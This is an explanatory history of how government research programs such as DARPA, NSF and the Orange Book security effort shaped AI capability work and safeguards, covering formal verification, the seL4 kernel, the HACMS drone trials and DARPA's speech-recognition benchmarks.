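# How government research funding shaped AI capabilities and AI safeguards

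## How a government research program sets an agenda

Government agencies have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, supplied most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's history of public funding for computing, *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Companies now spend far more on AI than any research agency does, but agencies still pay for work that companies have little reason to do.

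Much of this money goes out through programs. A program is a time-limited block of funded research with a stated goal, a budget and usually a manager who can redirect or stop the work. The goal influences which problems researchers take up and whether the budget covers any work on keeping the resulting systems safe.

### Capability work, assurance, safeguards and alignment

A car's automatic braking controller is the software that decides when to brake and how hard. Engineers who get it to spot a cyclist at night, or to stop the car in a shorter distance, are doing capability work, which is research meant to make a system do more or perform better. Other engineers might run the controller through thousands of simulated streets, or prove mathematically that it always responds to a warning signal within a tenth of a second. This work produces assurance, which is evidence from proof, testing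 or monitoring that a system will behave as required within stated limits. For example, tests on dry roads don't show that the car will stop safely on ice. The car may also have a second, much simpler device that tracks the distance to the obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the controller has failed to. This monitor is a safeguard, which is any method or device that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system.

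Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. If engineers train a car's controller on a score that only penalises collisions, for example, it may learn to keep the car parked, which earns a perfect score but is useless to the driver. Someone would notice that failure within a day, but alignment researchers worry about systems capable enough that a mismatch between the score and the intended goal is hard to see or correct.

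Research on AI capabilities and research on safeguards overlap. Better night vision makes a self-driving car's controller more capable and the car safer, so an agency could classify the same grant as either. Any figure for "safety spending" therefore depends on how the person counting separates the two.

### Four levers

Agencies steer research mainly through what they ask for, whom they select, how they measure progress and who they expect to take over the results.

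An agency states what it wants in a solicitation, the public document that describes the research and invites proposals. Omissions can matter as much as the stated goals. If the agency asks for shorter stopping distances and does not mention monitors, a team that sets aside a third of its budget for a monitor will look expensive beside its rivals. A broad solicitation leaves more of the choice to the applicant. FASEB's *Washington Update* reported in 2026 that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, plans to issue fewer but broader solicitations. Solicitations also give outsiders a public written record of an agency's aims, which is why David Widder and colleagues have studied those issued for defence research.

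DARPA officials shape a program's goal before they issue a solicitation. They evaluate every proposed program using eight questions written by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* begins with the program's objective, stated without jargon, then covers the limits of current practice, what is new in the approach, who would care if it succeeded, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success. A proposer can answer the one short question about risk by discussing the risk that the project fails, without mentioning harm that might follow if it works. ARPA-H (2024), a health research agency modeled on DARPA, keeps the eight questions and adds one on how a project will address cost, accessibility and user experience, and another on how the program might be misperceived or misused. To answer the question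 about misuse, a proposer has to consider the harm that a successful project could do. A funder that wanted safeguards in every program could similarly add a question about them.

By choosing whom to fund, an agency influences who works on its goal and where the next generation of researchers trains. In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, concentrated its AI money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office from 1966, could not recall funding any individual's work, because he thought lone researchers had plenty of other places to seek funding. Many graduate students from these large groups could not expect to build careers inside them, so they took the tools and methods elsewhere, according to the National Research Council. Applicants also adjust to an agency's programs before formal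 selection begins. In 2016 DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses* advised them to find a program manager who might like their idea, and to write to that person about how it fitted the manager's programs, before submitting anything.

Once work is under way, the measure of progress can replace the goal. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 English words from any speaker. An advisory board cut this to 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room. DARPA paid $3 million a year for five years, and one of the resulting systems may have exceeded the benchmarks. But nobody had settled the full details of the tests at the start, researchers and managers disagreed over whether the program had succeeded, and DARPA dropped the five-year follow-up that Roberts had planned. Progress on safeguards is also hard to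 measure because dangerous failures can be rare. An engineer can measure a vehicle's stopping distance in a morning, but a test may never reveal a dangerous failure that occurs once in ten million miles.

Transition is the handover of results to a military service, another agency or a company that will use them. A named recipient influences the design from the start, which is why DARPA built Strategic Computing, a large AI and computing program that it started in 1983, around one application each for the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. An agency can also create the customer, as DARPA did when it gave universities money to buy computer workstations. The National Research Council attributes 80 percent of Sun Microsystems' first-year sales to such purchases. Work on assurance often lacks an obvious recipient unless a regulator or a buyer insists on the evidence it produces.

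### Mission agencies and research councils

DARPA is a mission agency, which means it funds research to serve the needs of one part of government. Its program managers "conceive, plan, and oversee" the work, according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*. In the 1960s and 1970s they were usually academics on a two-year tour of duty, who knew the field and had opinions about where it should go. They relied on internal review and their own judgement, and a manager with a good idea typically had to convince only the head of the office and the director of the agency. This let one person combine a dozen contracts into a single effort. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which serves the American intelligence agencies, follows the same model. So does Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set up by the government in 2023 for ambitious civilian research,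 whose managers are called program directors. Under this model, managers can decide whether to include safeguards in a program based on their own priorities, without having to persuade a committee of researchers in the field.

A research council such as NSF mostly waits for researchers to propose their own ideas, then asks other researchers to judge them through peer review. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* describes the steps. A program officer sends each proposal to outside experts, who assess its intellectual merit and its broader impacts on society. The officer weighs their views along with other considerations, such as whether the field is new and needs more people, and makes a recommendation. A division director generally makes the final decision. Both officials are career civil servants, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. Peer review protects researchers from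 a single official's preferences, but it ties the agenda to what the field already values. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, criticises the agency for favouring overly conservative research. Suitable reviewers are also scarce for a topic with few established experts, as alignment was for years.

The two models have moved closer together. In December 2025, NSF lowered its usual minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, one of whom may in some cases come from its own staff (McKenzie 2026, *FYI science policy briefs*). In a memorandum, the agency attributed the change to a 43-day government shutdown and a much smaller workforce. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, then announced a larger role for prizes and for payments tied to technical milestones. He promised that where the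 agency gives direction, it will specify "the objective, never the method". He also proposed "Golden Tickets", which would let one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might turn down.

Political control has tightened as well. In August 2025 the White House (2025) ordered every agency head to designate a senior appointee to set up a process for reviewing funding announcements and grants, and made peer review advisory. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed going further by giving political appointees approval powers and letting agencies end active grants at any time. NSF had planned to align its rules with that proposal but dropped the plan for the time being in November, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

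### Early public funding for AI

AI began with little public money dedicated to it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and companies covered the costs of their own staff. But the military was already funding much of the surrounding science. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, it provided about 80 percent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, with MIT and Stanford receiving a disproportionate share. Funding for AI grew after 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. Licklider justified AI to the Pentagon as a route to better command-and-control systems, but he wanted to advance interactive computing in general. MIT's Project MAC, which ARPA funded from 1963 so that many people could share one computer, spent roughly a third of its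 $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The leading researchers considered themselves essentially free from having to produce immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. Project MAC also funded a kind of safeguard, though one unrelated to AI. Its Multics operating system protected people who shared a machine from one another by controlling which users could reach which data.

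The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, passed during the Vietnam War, barred the military from funding research without a direct and apparent connection to a military function. The law was short-lived, but according to the National Research Council, it and the political climate behind it pushed defence research towards shorter-term work long afterwards. Some basic computing research moved to NSF. Roberts had turned AI into a formal program with its own budget line, which exposed it to scrutiny from the Pentagon and Congress. Heilmeier, who came from industry, then pressed for applications and more formal management. Funding for the three main university laboratories did not fall much, but DARPA wanted interim reports and tangible results.

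Britain made deeper cuts. In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, surveyed the field for the country's science research council and judged it harshly, especially robotics. AI research then survived at only a few British universities until 1983, when the government responded to a Japanese computing project with the £350 million Alvey program, which revived the field. Accounts differ on how much Lighthill's report mattered in America. The historian James Fleck linked it, together with a similar American review, to a shift of DARPA money out of robotics, while Saul Amarel, who later headed DARPA's computing office, maintained that it had no effect there. The American field did not shrink. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main AI interest group in computing's professional society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978.

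### What a program changed

Four questions help in judging any of these programs. What goal did the agency write down? What did the researchers build? What safeguard work went on alongside, and who paid for it? What evidence is there that the funding made the difference? Solicitations, budgets and technical reports can usually answer the first three. The fourth requires estimating what would have been built without the program, which archives don't record.

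Agencies follow researchers as well as lead them, as DARPA did in its program on very large scale integrated circuits, chips that pack many thousands of components together. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox were already developing new ways to design such chips in the mid-1970s. In 1976 DARPA commissioned a study of what it might support in the area, which Mead wrote with two others. The program began in 1978, and many if not most of the participants were early adopters of the Mead-Conway methods, so the agenda came largely from the people who received the grants. Ivan Sutherland, who also co-wrote the study and had earlier headed ARPA's computing office, made the general point that "good research comes from the researchers themselves rather than from the outside." The program contributed to commercial workstations and processors, but it probably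 did more to speed up and spread an existing line of work than to start one.

Written goals can also suggest a change in research that never happened. After the Mansfield Amendment, some program managers assumed they only needed to redescribe existing projects with more emphasis on applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were frequently right. A military-sounding objective is therefore weak evidence that the research changed, and so is an objective that mentions safety.

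Participants in government research programs tend to give the funder a great deal of credit. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, write that autonomous vehicles and digital assistants "may never have come into being" without the ambition of DARPA's leaders. As insiders, they know what the agency's computing office paid for, but they are less able to judge what companies or other governments would have done a few years later. Patents offer evidence that does not depend on memory. *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* uses all the AI patents filed at the US patent office to estimate how strongly each one influenced later chains of invention, and examines the part that government grants and departments played. But even if a patent had a strong influence, someone else might have filed a similar one the following year. Comparing funded with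 unfunded research is also hard because, as Faherty points out, there is no widely accepted measure of the quality of scientific output.

Timing gives better clues about a program's influence. If the work was well under way before the solicitation appeared, the program deserves less credit for it. If the work continues after the program's funding ends, it had other support, as when IBM kept investing in speech recognition after DARPA ended its program in the 1970s. The British cuts are closer to an experiment, because most of the research ended when public funding did. They are decent evidence that funding affects how much AI research a country does, but much weaker evidence about whether a funder can change the direction of that research.

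## Proving software correct, a safeguard funded apart from AI

In the 1970s and 1980s the US government paid for a lot of assurance research, but most of the money was for computer security and had little to do with AI. Defence agencies wanted to keep classified files safe on computers that many people shared, and they hoped mathematicians could prove the software secure. They backed formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a design or program meets a written specification.

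### A small proof and what it leaves out

Suppose an engineer is writing the part of a car's software that receives a braking request, r, as a whole number and sends a command to the brakes. The brakes accept only values from 0 (released) to 100 (full force). The specification has two clauses: the command must always lie between 0 and 100, and if r already lies in that range, the command must equal r. The code is three lines long:

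```
if r < 0:    return 0
if r > 100:  return 100
return r
```

Every whole number is below 0, above 100 or in range. If r is below 0, the code returns 0, and if r is above 100, it returns 100. Both results are allowed. Otherwise the code reaches its last line and returns r unchanged, as the second clause requires. This completes the proof, which covers every request, including those no tester would think to try. A computer could test all 4.3 billion values of a single 32-bit input, but two such inputs have about 18 quintillion combinations, and real software has far more.

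The proof assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, that the processor runs it correctly and that r reflects how hard the car needs to brake. The specification also doesn't cover requests that exceed full force. If someone changed the second line to return 0 instead of 100, the car would release its brakes on any such request, but the code would still satisfy both clauses and a proof checker would accept it.

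### Proof for military secrets

By the late 1960s, people with different security clearances were starting to use the same computers at the same time. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how badly existing software handled this. Military teams that seriously tried to break into these systems seemed always to succeed, even after expensive repairs. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought even a failed break-in would prove little, since the attackers might have lacked skill or imagination. In 1972 a panel he had commissioned proposed an $8 million research program based on his idea of a security kernel. A security kernel is a small core of software that checks every request for data, so that mistakes in the rest of the operating system can't expose secrets.

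A proof of security needs an exact definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation, a military research contractor, wrote one with Air Force money. Under their rules, software can't read files above its clearance, and software that is reading secret files can't write to less classified ones. The ban on writing downward stops a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but secretly copies classified data into a less classified file. But software can also leak information without writing to a file, for example by signalling through its use of a shared resource. A proof that a kernel followed the two rules did not rule out these "covert channels", and engineers found they could slow them but not close them all.

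Several agencies paid for attempts to build and verify such systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, funded a "Provably Secure Operating System" at SRI International, a Californian research institute. After seven years, the project's report suggested that the P in the system's initials might stand for "potentially". DARPA wholly or partly funded at least four other secure operating systems, including one at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose developers verified 35 to 40 percent of the kernel and never finished. The Air Force, DARPA and the computer maker Honeywell also agreed to rebuild the Multics operating system around a security kernel. The work stopped when the funding arrangements collapsed in 1976, which suggests that Honeywell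 would not have paid for it alone.

In 1978 Stephen Walker, who had run DARPA's computer security work, launched a Computer Security Initiative from the office of the Secretary of Defense. He wanted companies to build secure products and the government to grade them. By 1980 he had made verification the initiative's "single primary technology development activity". A new computer security center within NSA published the grading criteria in August 1983, in what the industry called the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) later issued the criteria as a formal standard. The classes ran from C1 to A1, above a bottom class for products with minimal protection. Few products reached A1, according to Lipner's counts, which include repeat evaluations of updated products.

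| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 and C2 | Users control access to their own files | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces rules on who may read it | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | The developer documents a security model and, for B3, argues convincingly that the design fits it | 11 |
| A1 | The developer uses formal methods to show that the design fits the model | 4 |

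The A1 requirement applied to the design, not to the code. A higher class, A2, was planned for verified code, but too few people could do the verification. Specialists using Gypsy, a verification tool from the University of Texas, managed perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people had the necessary training. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, called verifying only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", because one team could verify a design while another wrote code that did something else. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that checking the design would expose the worst flaws soonest. Both sides had a point. In early projects at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the code drifted so far from the design that the verifiers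 derived their specification from the code. The company later made its verifiers read the code as well, and its network security system, Blacker, reached A1 in 1991.

NSA's center endorsed three sets of tools for A1 work: Gypsy, SRI's and the System Development Corporation's. Security funding had helped develop them. Endorsement required developers to convert their tools to run on Multics, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines, and it made the tools subject to export controls. Walker complained to NSA's managers that their staff were killing the technologies they should have been promoting.

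The products also sold badly. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a kernel for its VAX computers that its engineers believed could earn an A1 rating. But the project, conceived in 1981, reached full field testing only in late 1989, when customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Lipner, the responsible manager, cancelled it because he thought it would lose money. The government had paid for the tools and the research, but it did not reliably buy the resulting products. Its buyers wrote strong security requirements into their requests for proposals, then diluted or waived them.

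The lower grades had more effect. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, although Lipner considers it an open question whether they would have added the same features anyway. Donald MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* is a history of the field. According to Clayton's review, *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, it explains how verification promised so much and delivered so little.

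### The dispute over missile defence software

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system of weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have to track the missiles and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria, joined the program's advisory panel on computing and resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* he argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the software. The Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys, so the designers could not know what to specify. The first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would end before anyone could correct a mistake. He did not expect formal verification to help, because researchers had verified only small programs and would have no adequate specification to work from.

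Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology took the other side in a debate at MIT that autumn. They agreed that a single, tightly coordinated program would be unreliable, but proposed many battle stations that could fight largely on their own, so that a fault in one would leave the others working and engineers could test the system in parts. Other supporters cited the telephone network, whose enormous software system worked nearly all the time, and argued that even an imperfect defence could deter an attack. Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share data, and that telephone software had improved through years of daily use without an enemy trying to defeat it.

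The existing missile-warning system had already produced the kinds of failure that worried Parnas. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that on October 5, 1960, the system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying the system, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm. In June 1980, a faulty chip put random digits in the "missiles detected" field of routine test messages, and bomber crews started their engines. Most proofs about software assume that the hardware works, so they would have missed this failure too. People had time to notice the errors in both cases, but a system for shooting down missiles within minutes might not allow that.

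Parnas had the stronger argument about confidence, because his opponents offered reasons why the system might work but no way to find out before a war. Still, their idea of containing faults through the system's architecture did not depend on proving everything correct, and engineers later used a similar idea on a much smaller problem. The missile defence system was never built (Jacky, 2023, *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*), so neither side's prediction was tested.

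### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 a team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, completed the kind of code proof that the Orange Book had given up on. The team worked on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine. It isolates the system's other components from one another and lets them communicate only through channels the designer has allowed. The team proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification permits. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, enter an infinite loop or be compromised by an attack that overruns its memory.

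Klein and colleagues (2009) report that designing and building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into seL4 itself. For a kernel of 8,700 lines, those 11 person-years work out at roughly three lines per working day. That is within the range Gypsy's users had managed in the early 1980s, but unlike them, the seL4 team completed its proof. The team estimated that designing, building and verifying a new kernel the same way would take eight person-years, about twice the estimated effort of building one conventionally with no assurance.

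Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and verification then uncovered 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Later changes could take much longer to verify than to write. One simple new function took a day to write and less than a week to verify, while a set of larger features took a few months to build and one and a half to two years of work to re-verify.

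The team stated that its original proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* explains that later work removed the need to trust the compiler and added proofs that software can't read or change data without permission. These proofs don't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations, one of the covert channels known since the 1970s.

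### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The main goal of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in the early 2010s, was vehicle software that was functionally correct and met appropriate safety and security requirements, according to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the program, write in *The HACMS program* that two existing pieces of verified software, seL4 and the CompCert compiler from the French national computing institute INRIA, gave DARPA the confidence to fund the work. DARPA therefore deserves more credit for getting verified software into vehicles than for creating it.

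The program measured progress by whether hired attackers could break in. At the start, DARPA gave them six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight. They also gained enough access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots, that they could have crashed or diverted it.

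Over the next 16 months the researchers replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors and that it would discard any command without valid credentials. The attackers then had another six weeks but could not break in remotely. In the second phase the researchers put seL4 on the computer that managed the mission and deliberately left an unverified camera application running beside the critical software. They gave the attackers full administrator control of the camera's part of the system. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not get out of that part of the system or disrupt the flight.

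In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by members of the project, adds that Boeing's engineers did most of the re-engineering, rather than verification researchers.

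Schell's caution about failed break-ins applies here too. However, these attackers had the source code and a foothold inside the system, and the proofs about seL4 explain why they could not get further. DARPA excluded attacks on the hardware, and radio jamming could still have cut the quadcopter off from its operator. The researchers had proofs about the kernel and some other components, but only an informal argument connecting these to the security of the whole vehicle.

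Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would demand proofs, which would push contractors to learn the methods and use them in civilian products such as pacemakers. The Orange Book had depended on a similar hope. Congress responded with a clause in a defence authorization act telling the Pentagon to study the program's methods, according to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*. This fell well short of requiring the Pentagon to buy verified software. Even so, seL4 is now used in cars, aerospace, infrastructure, secure communications and defence, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

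### Why the methods did not carry over to learned systems

None of these proofs could show whether the vision software had correctly recognised what was in front of the camera. The HACMS researchers chose that software as an example of what they would not verify, and protected the rest of the vehicle from it. Isolating the software is enough if the vehicle can fly safely without the camera, but not if it relies on the camera to steer.

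To prove that a vision system recognises cyclists, someone would first have to specify which arrangements of pixels show a cyclist. Nobody knows how to write that down, so engineers train such systems on labelled examples. The examples aren't a full specification, because a system can get every one right and still fail on the next image. The seL4 team, by contrast, could describe the intended behaviour of their whole kernel in 4,900 lines.

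Training a network also removes much of what makes a proof manageable. The seL4 proof relies on more than 150 invariants, facts that remain true whatever the kernel does, such as every reference in use pointing to the right type of object. The kernel's designers knew why these facts should hold and could rearrange the code when a proof became too difficult. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying software that already exists, because it is easier to develop the code and its proof together. Training produces a finished set of numbers, and no designer can explain why each one is there.

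Researchers can still prove narrower properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labour that made A1 so expensive, but people would still have to decide what to prove.

A verified monitor avoids some of these difficulties. In its last phase, HACMS gave both aircraft software that overrides everything else if one is about to leave a permitted area. The rule is easy to specify, and the monitor can enforce it whether the fault lies in handwritten code or a trained network. But the monitor covers only harms that someone has thought of and that it can measure. For example, a helicopter that stays inside its permitted area can still hit a power line that its vision system failed to recognise.

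## Speech, language and digital assistants under government tests

After its disputed speech program of the 1970s, DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s as part of its Strategic Computing program. This time it worked out the tests with the researchers early on and repeated them every few months. These tests probably influenced language research more than any of DARPA's written goals did.

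When the goal is "a machine that understands speech", researchers can argue that almost any project contributes to it. If their software is scored, they can change it, run it on some test sentences and keep the change if the errors fall. If the funder also compares every group's score at the next meeting, a group has little reason to spend a year on something the score doesn't measure.

### The common task method

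The tests were partly a response to John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 he chaired a committee whose report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he published a letter accusing speech researchers of using glamour and deceit to attract money. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did little or failed obscurely, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge from them. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech research, Liberman (2010) reports that most other American groups then kept to very limited problems or stayed out of the field for about a decade.

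Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, had to convince sceptics that it would avoid glamour and deceit. He had research groups compete under the "common task method", which Jelinek's group already used inside IBM. Every group works on the same problem with the same training data. The organiser holds back other data for the test, software scores each group's output by a rule fixed in advance, and the groups regularly compare results. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. They also point out that researchers in information retrieval had promoted shared tests since the 1960s.

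The first test took place in March 1987. It used queries about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the following year, chose the test material. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes how two contractors, Carnegie Mellon and the engineering firm BBN, each had to process 100 recorded sentences. Volunteers also visited both laboratories to read 30 sentences aloud, but the systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five in half an hour.

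This test was less strict than the method's description suggests. The bureau drew the test sentences from a list BBN had written, both contractors had the whole list, and some of their grammars matched it. Each laboratory also used its own scoring software. The bureau supplied standard software for the next test, in October 1987. Pallett (1988) reports in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* that the bureau also withheld some recordings for future use, and that researchers agreed on a standard training set that excluded the speakers in the June 1988 test.

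### Counting the errors

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. Software lines up the system's output with the correct text in the way that gives the lowest total penalty for errors. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives sample sentences from the naval task, including "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" Suppose a system outputs "show how many ship were in Galveston May". It has inserted "show", replaced "ships" with "ship" and dropped "3rd". Its word error rate is these three errors divided by the eight words in the original sentence, or 37.5 percent. Without the alignment step, comparing the two sentences position by position would count all eight words as wrong.

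The system also got six of the eight words right, so its developers could report 75 percent correct, a figure that ignores the inserted word. Pallett gives 96 percent of words correct as representative of the best results in October 1987, but the corresponding error rate, which counts insertions as well as substitutions and deletions, was 6.5 percent.

The software that counted errors automatically also had flaws. When most of the output is wrong, it matches some words by chance and misclassifies many of the errors. In one simulation that Pallett describes, the true rate of deleted words was 26.9 percent, but the software reported 0.16 percent.

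### From naval queries to broadcast news

Carnegie Mellon's 1987 Sphinx system recognised continuous speech from people whose voices were not in its training data. Its early test set had 150 sentences from 15 speakers, according to *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*. In *The SPHINX speech recognition system*, Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989) reported a word accuracy of 96 percent with a grammar and 82 percent without one. The grammar restricted which words could follow one another, which reduced the perplexity, roughly the number of words the system has to choose between at each point, from 997 to 60. Much of the system's accuracy therefore came from limiting what people could say. By 1990 BBN's system had reached 98 percent with a grammar of the same perplexity.

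DARPA then moved on to harder material. Pallett's *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (1992) describes a new task that used a large vocabulary and text from the Wall Street Journal. By 1998 the systems had to transcribe broadcast news in English and other languages, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues. Because the tasks changed, error rates did not fall steadily from one test to the next. In 1994 one group cut its error rate on spontaneous dictation from 26 to 20 percent by doubling its vocabulary to 40,000 words and adding about 1,000 more from spontaneous speech. Its error rate was still far higher than Sphinx's 4 percent because the task was much harder.

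Human performance is a steadier standard for comparison. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. About two decades later, several companies reported error rates on telephone conversations that fell within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness doubt that this made the machines as good as people.

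### How the tests helped statistical methods

Before the tests, many language researchers wrote rules by hand, based on what linguists knew about sounds and grammar. Jelinek's group at IBM had used statistics since the 1970s. A typical statistical recogniser relies on a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly fragments of sounds. Each state has a probability of producing a given acoustic measurement and a probability of leading to each next state. Researchers estimate these probabilities from recordings.

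Shared training data suited this approach because software could set thousands of probabilities automatically, and more recordings usually improved the estimates. A linguist might write a correct rule about a rare construction and see no change in the test score. Knowledge of speech was still useful, however. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* describes how Sphinx's developers added it to their statistical models, for example by modelling the sounds in common function words separately.

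Some researchers changed their minds at DARPA's meetings. Bob Moore recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he first heard Jelinek speak, in 1984, he was sure the statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often at events organised by DARPA and the field's professional association, and gradually came round. Kenneth Church had also resisted statistics. When Liberman suggested in the late 1970s that he count how often sound patterns occurred, Church quoted one of his professors at MIT: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading advocate of statistics.

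Accounts differ on how much credit DARPA deserves. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that DARPA first developed probabilistic modelling in its speech work, and that this modelling later led to a broader family of machine learning methods. Liberman's history gives IBM a much larger role. IBM was using both the statistics and the style of testing before Wayne's program began, so DARPA more likely sped up their spread than created them.

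### Text retrieval and translation

In 1989 government researchers began planning TIPSTER, a program on searching and analysing text. Most of the planning took place in meetings at DARPA's headquarters. Prange's *Evaluation Driven Research* calls evaluation the program's foundation. Retrieval needed different scores because a query can have many good answers. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returns. If a library holds 12 relevant documents and a system returns 10 documents, six of them relevant, its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 50 percent.

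Judges at NIST's Text Retrieval Conference cannot read every document for every query, so they assess documents that at least one competing system has returned. Evaluators commonly treat the rest as irrelevant. This saves a lot of labour, but it can put a new method at a disadvantage if it finds relevant documents that every earlier system missed.

Translation also has many right answers. BLEU, an automatic score published in 2002, measures how many short sequences of words a system's output shares with several human translations. DARPA's GALE program used a more laborious measure. Its yearly tests, described in NIST's *Past Projects*, counted the edits needed to make the output fluent and accurate.

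All this work required data that many groups could use. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues explain that the Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 because DARPA's early successes had shown the need for a permanent organisation to store and distribute data. By then, a group without a DARPA contract could try its methods on much of the same material as DARPA's contractors.

### Honest results and a narrower field

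Church recalls that before the tests, during the AI boom of his student years, researchers would finish a grant, declare its problems solved and propose something more ambitious. When he was preparing a 1988 paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him, wrongly, that this problem and all of syntax were already solved. Reviewers also tended to favour papers from their own school of thought. A common test allowed an unknown group to show that it had outperformed a famous one.

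Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel like they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman argues that proof of gradual progress helped DARPA justify decades of funding without a breakthrough product, and that many small improvements eventually made speech recognition and translation usable. Researchers also kept using the method when no funder required it, which suggests they found it valuable.

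Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about how their field had changed. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA, with no required deliverables, and a small community that judged demonstrations by eye. One credited the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year. Others named Wayne, who had started 15 years earlier. These memories probably make the change look sharper than it was, since DARPA had already become more demanding in the 1970s.

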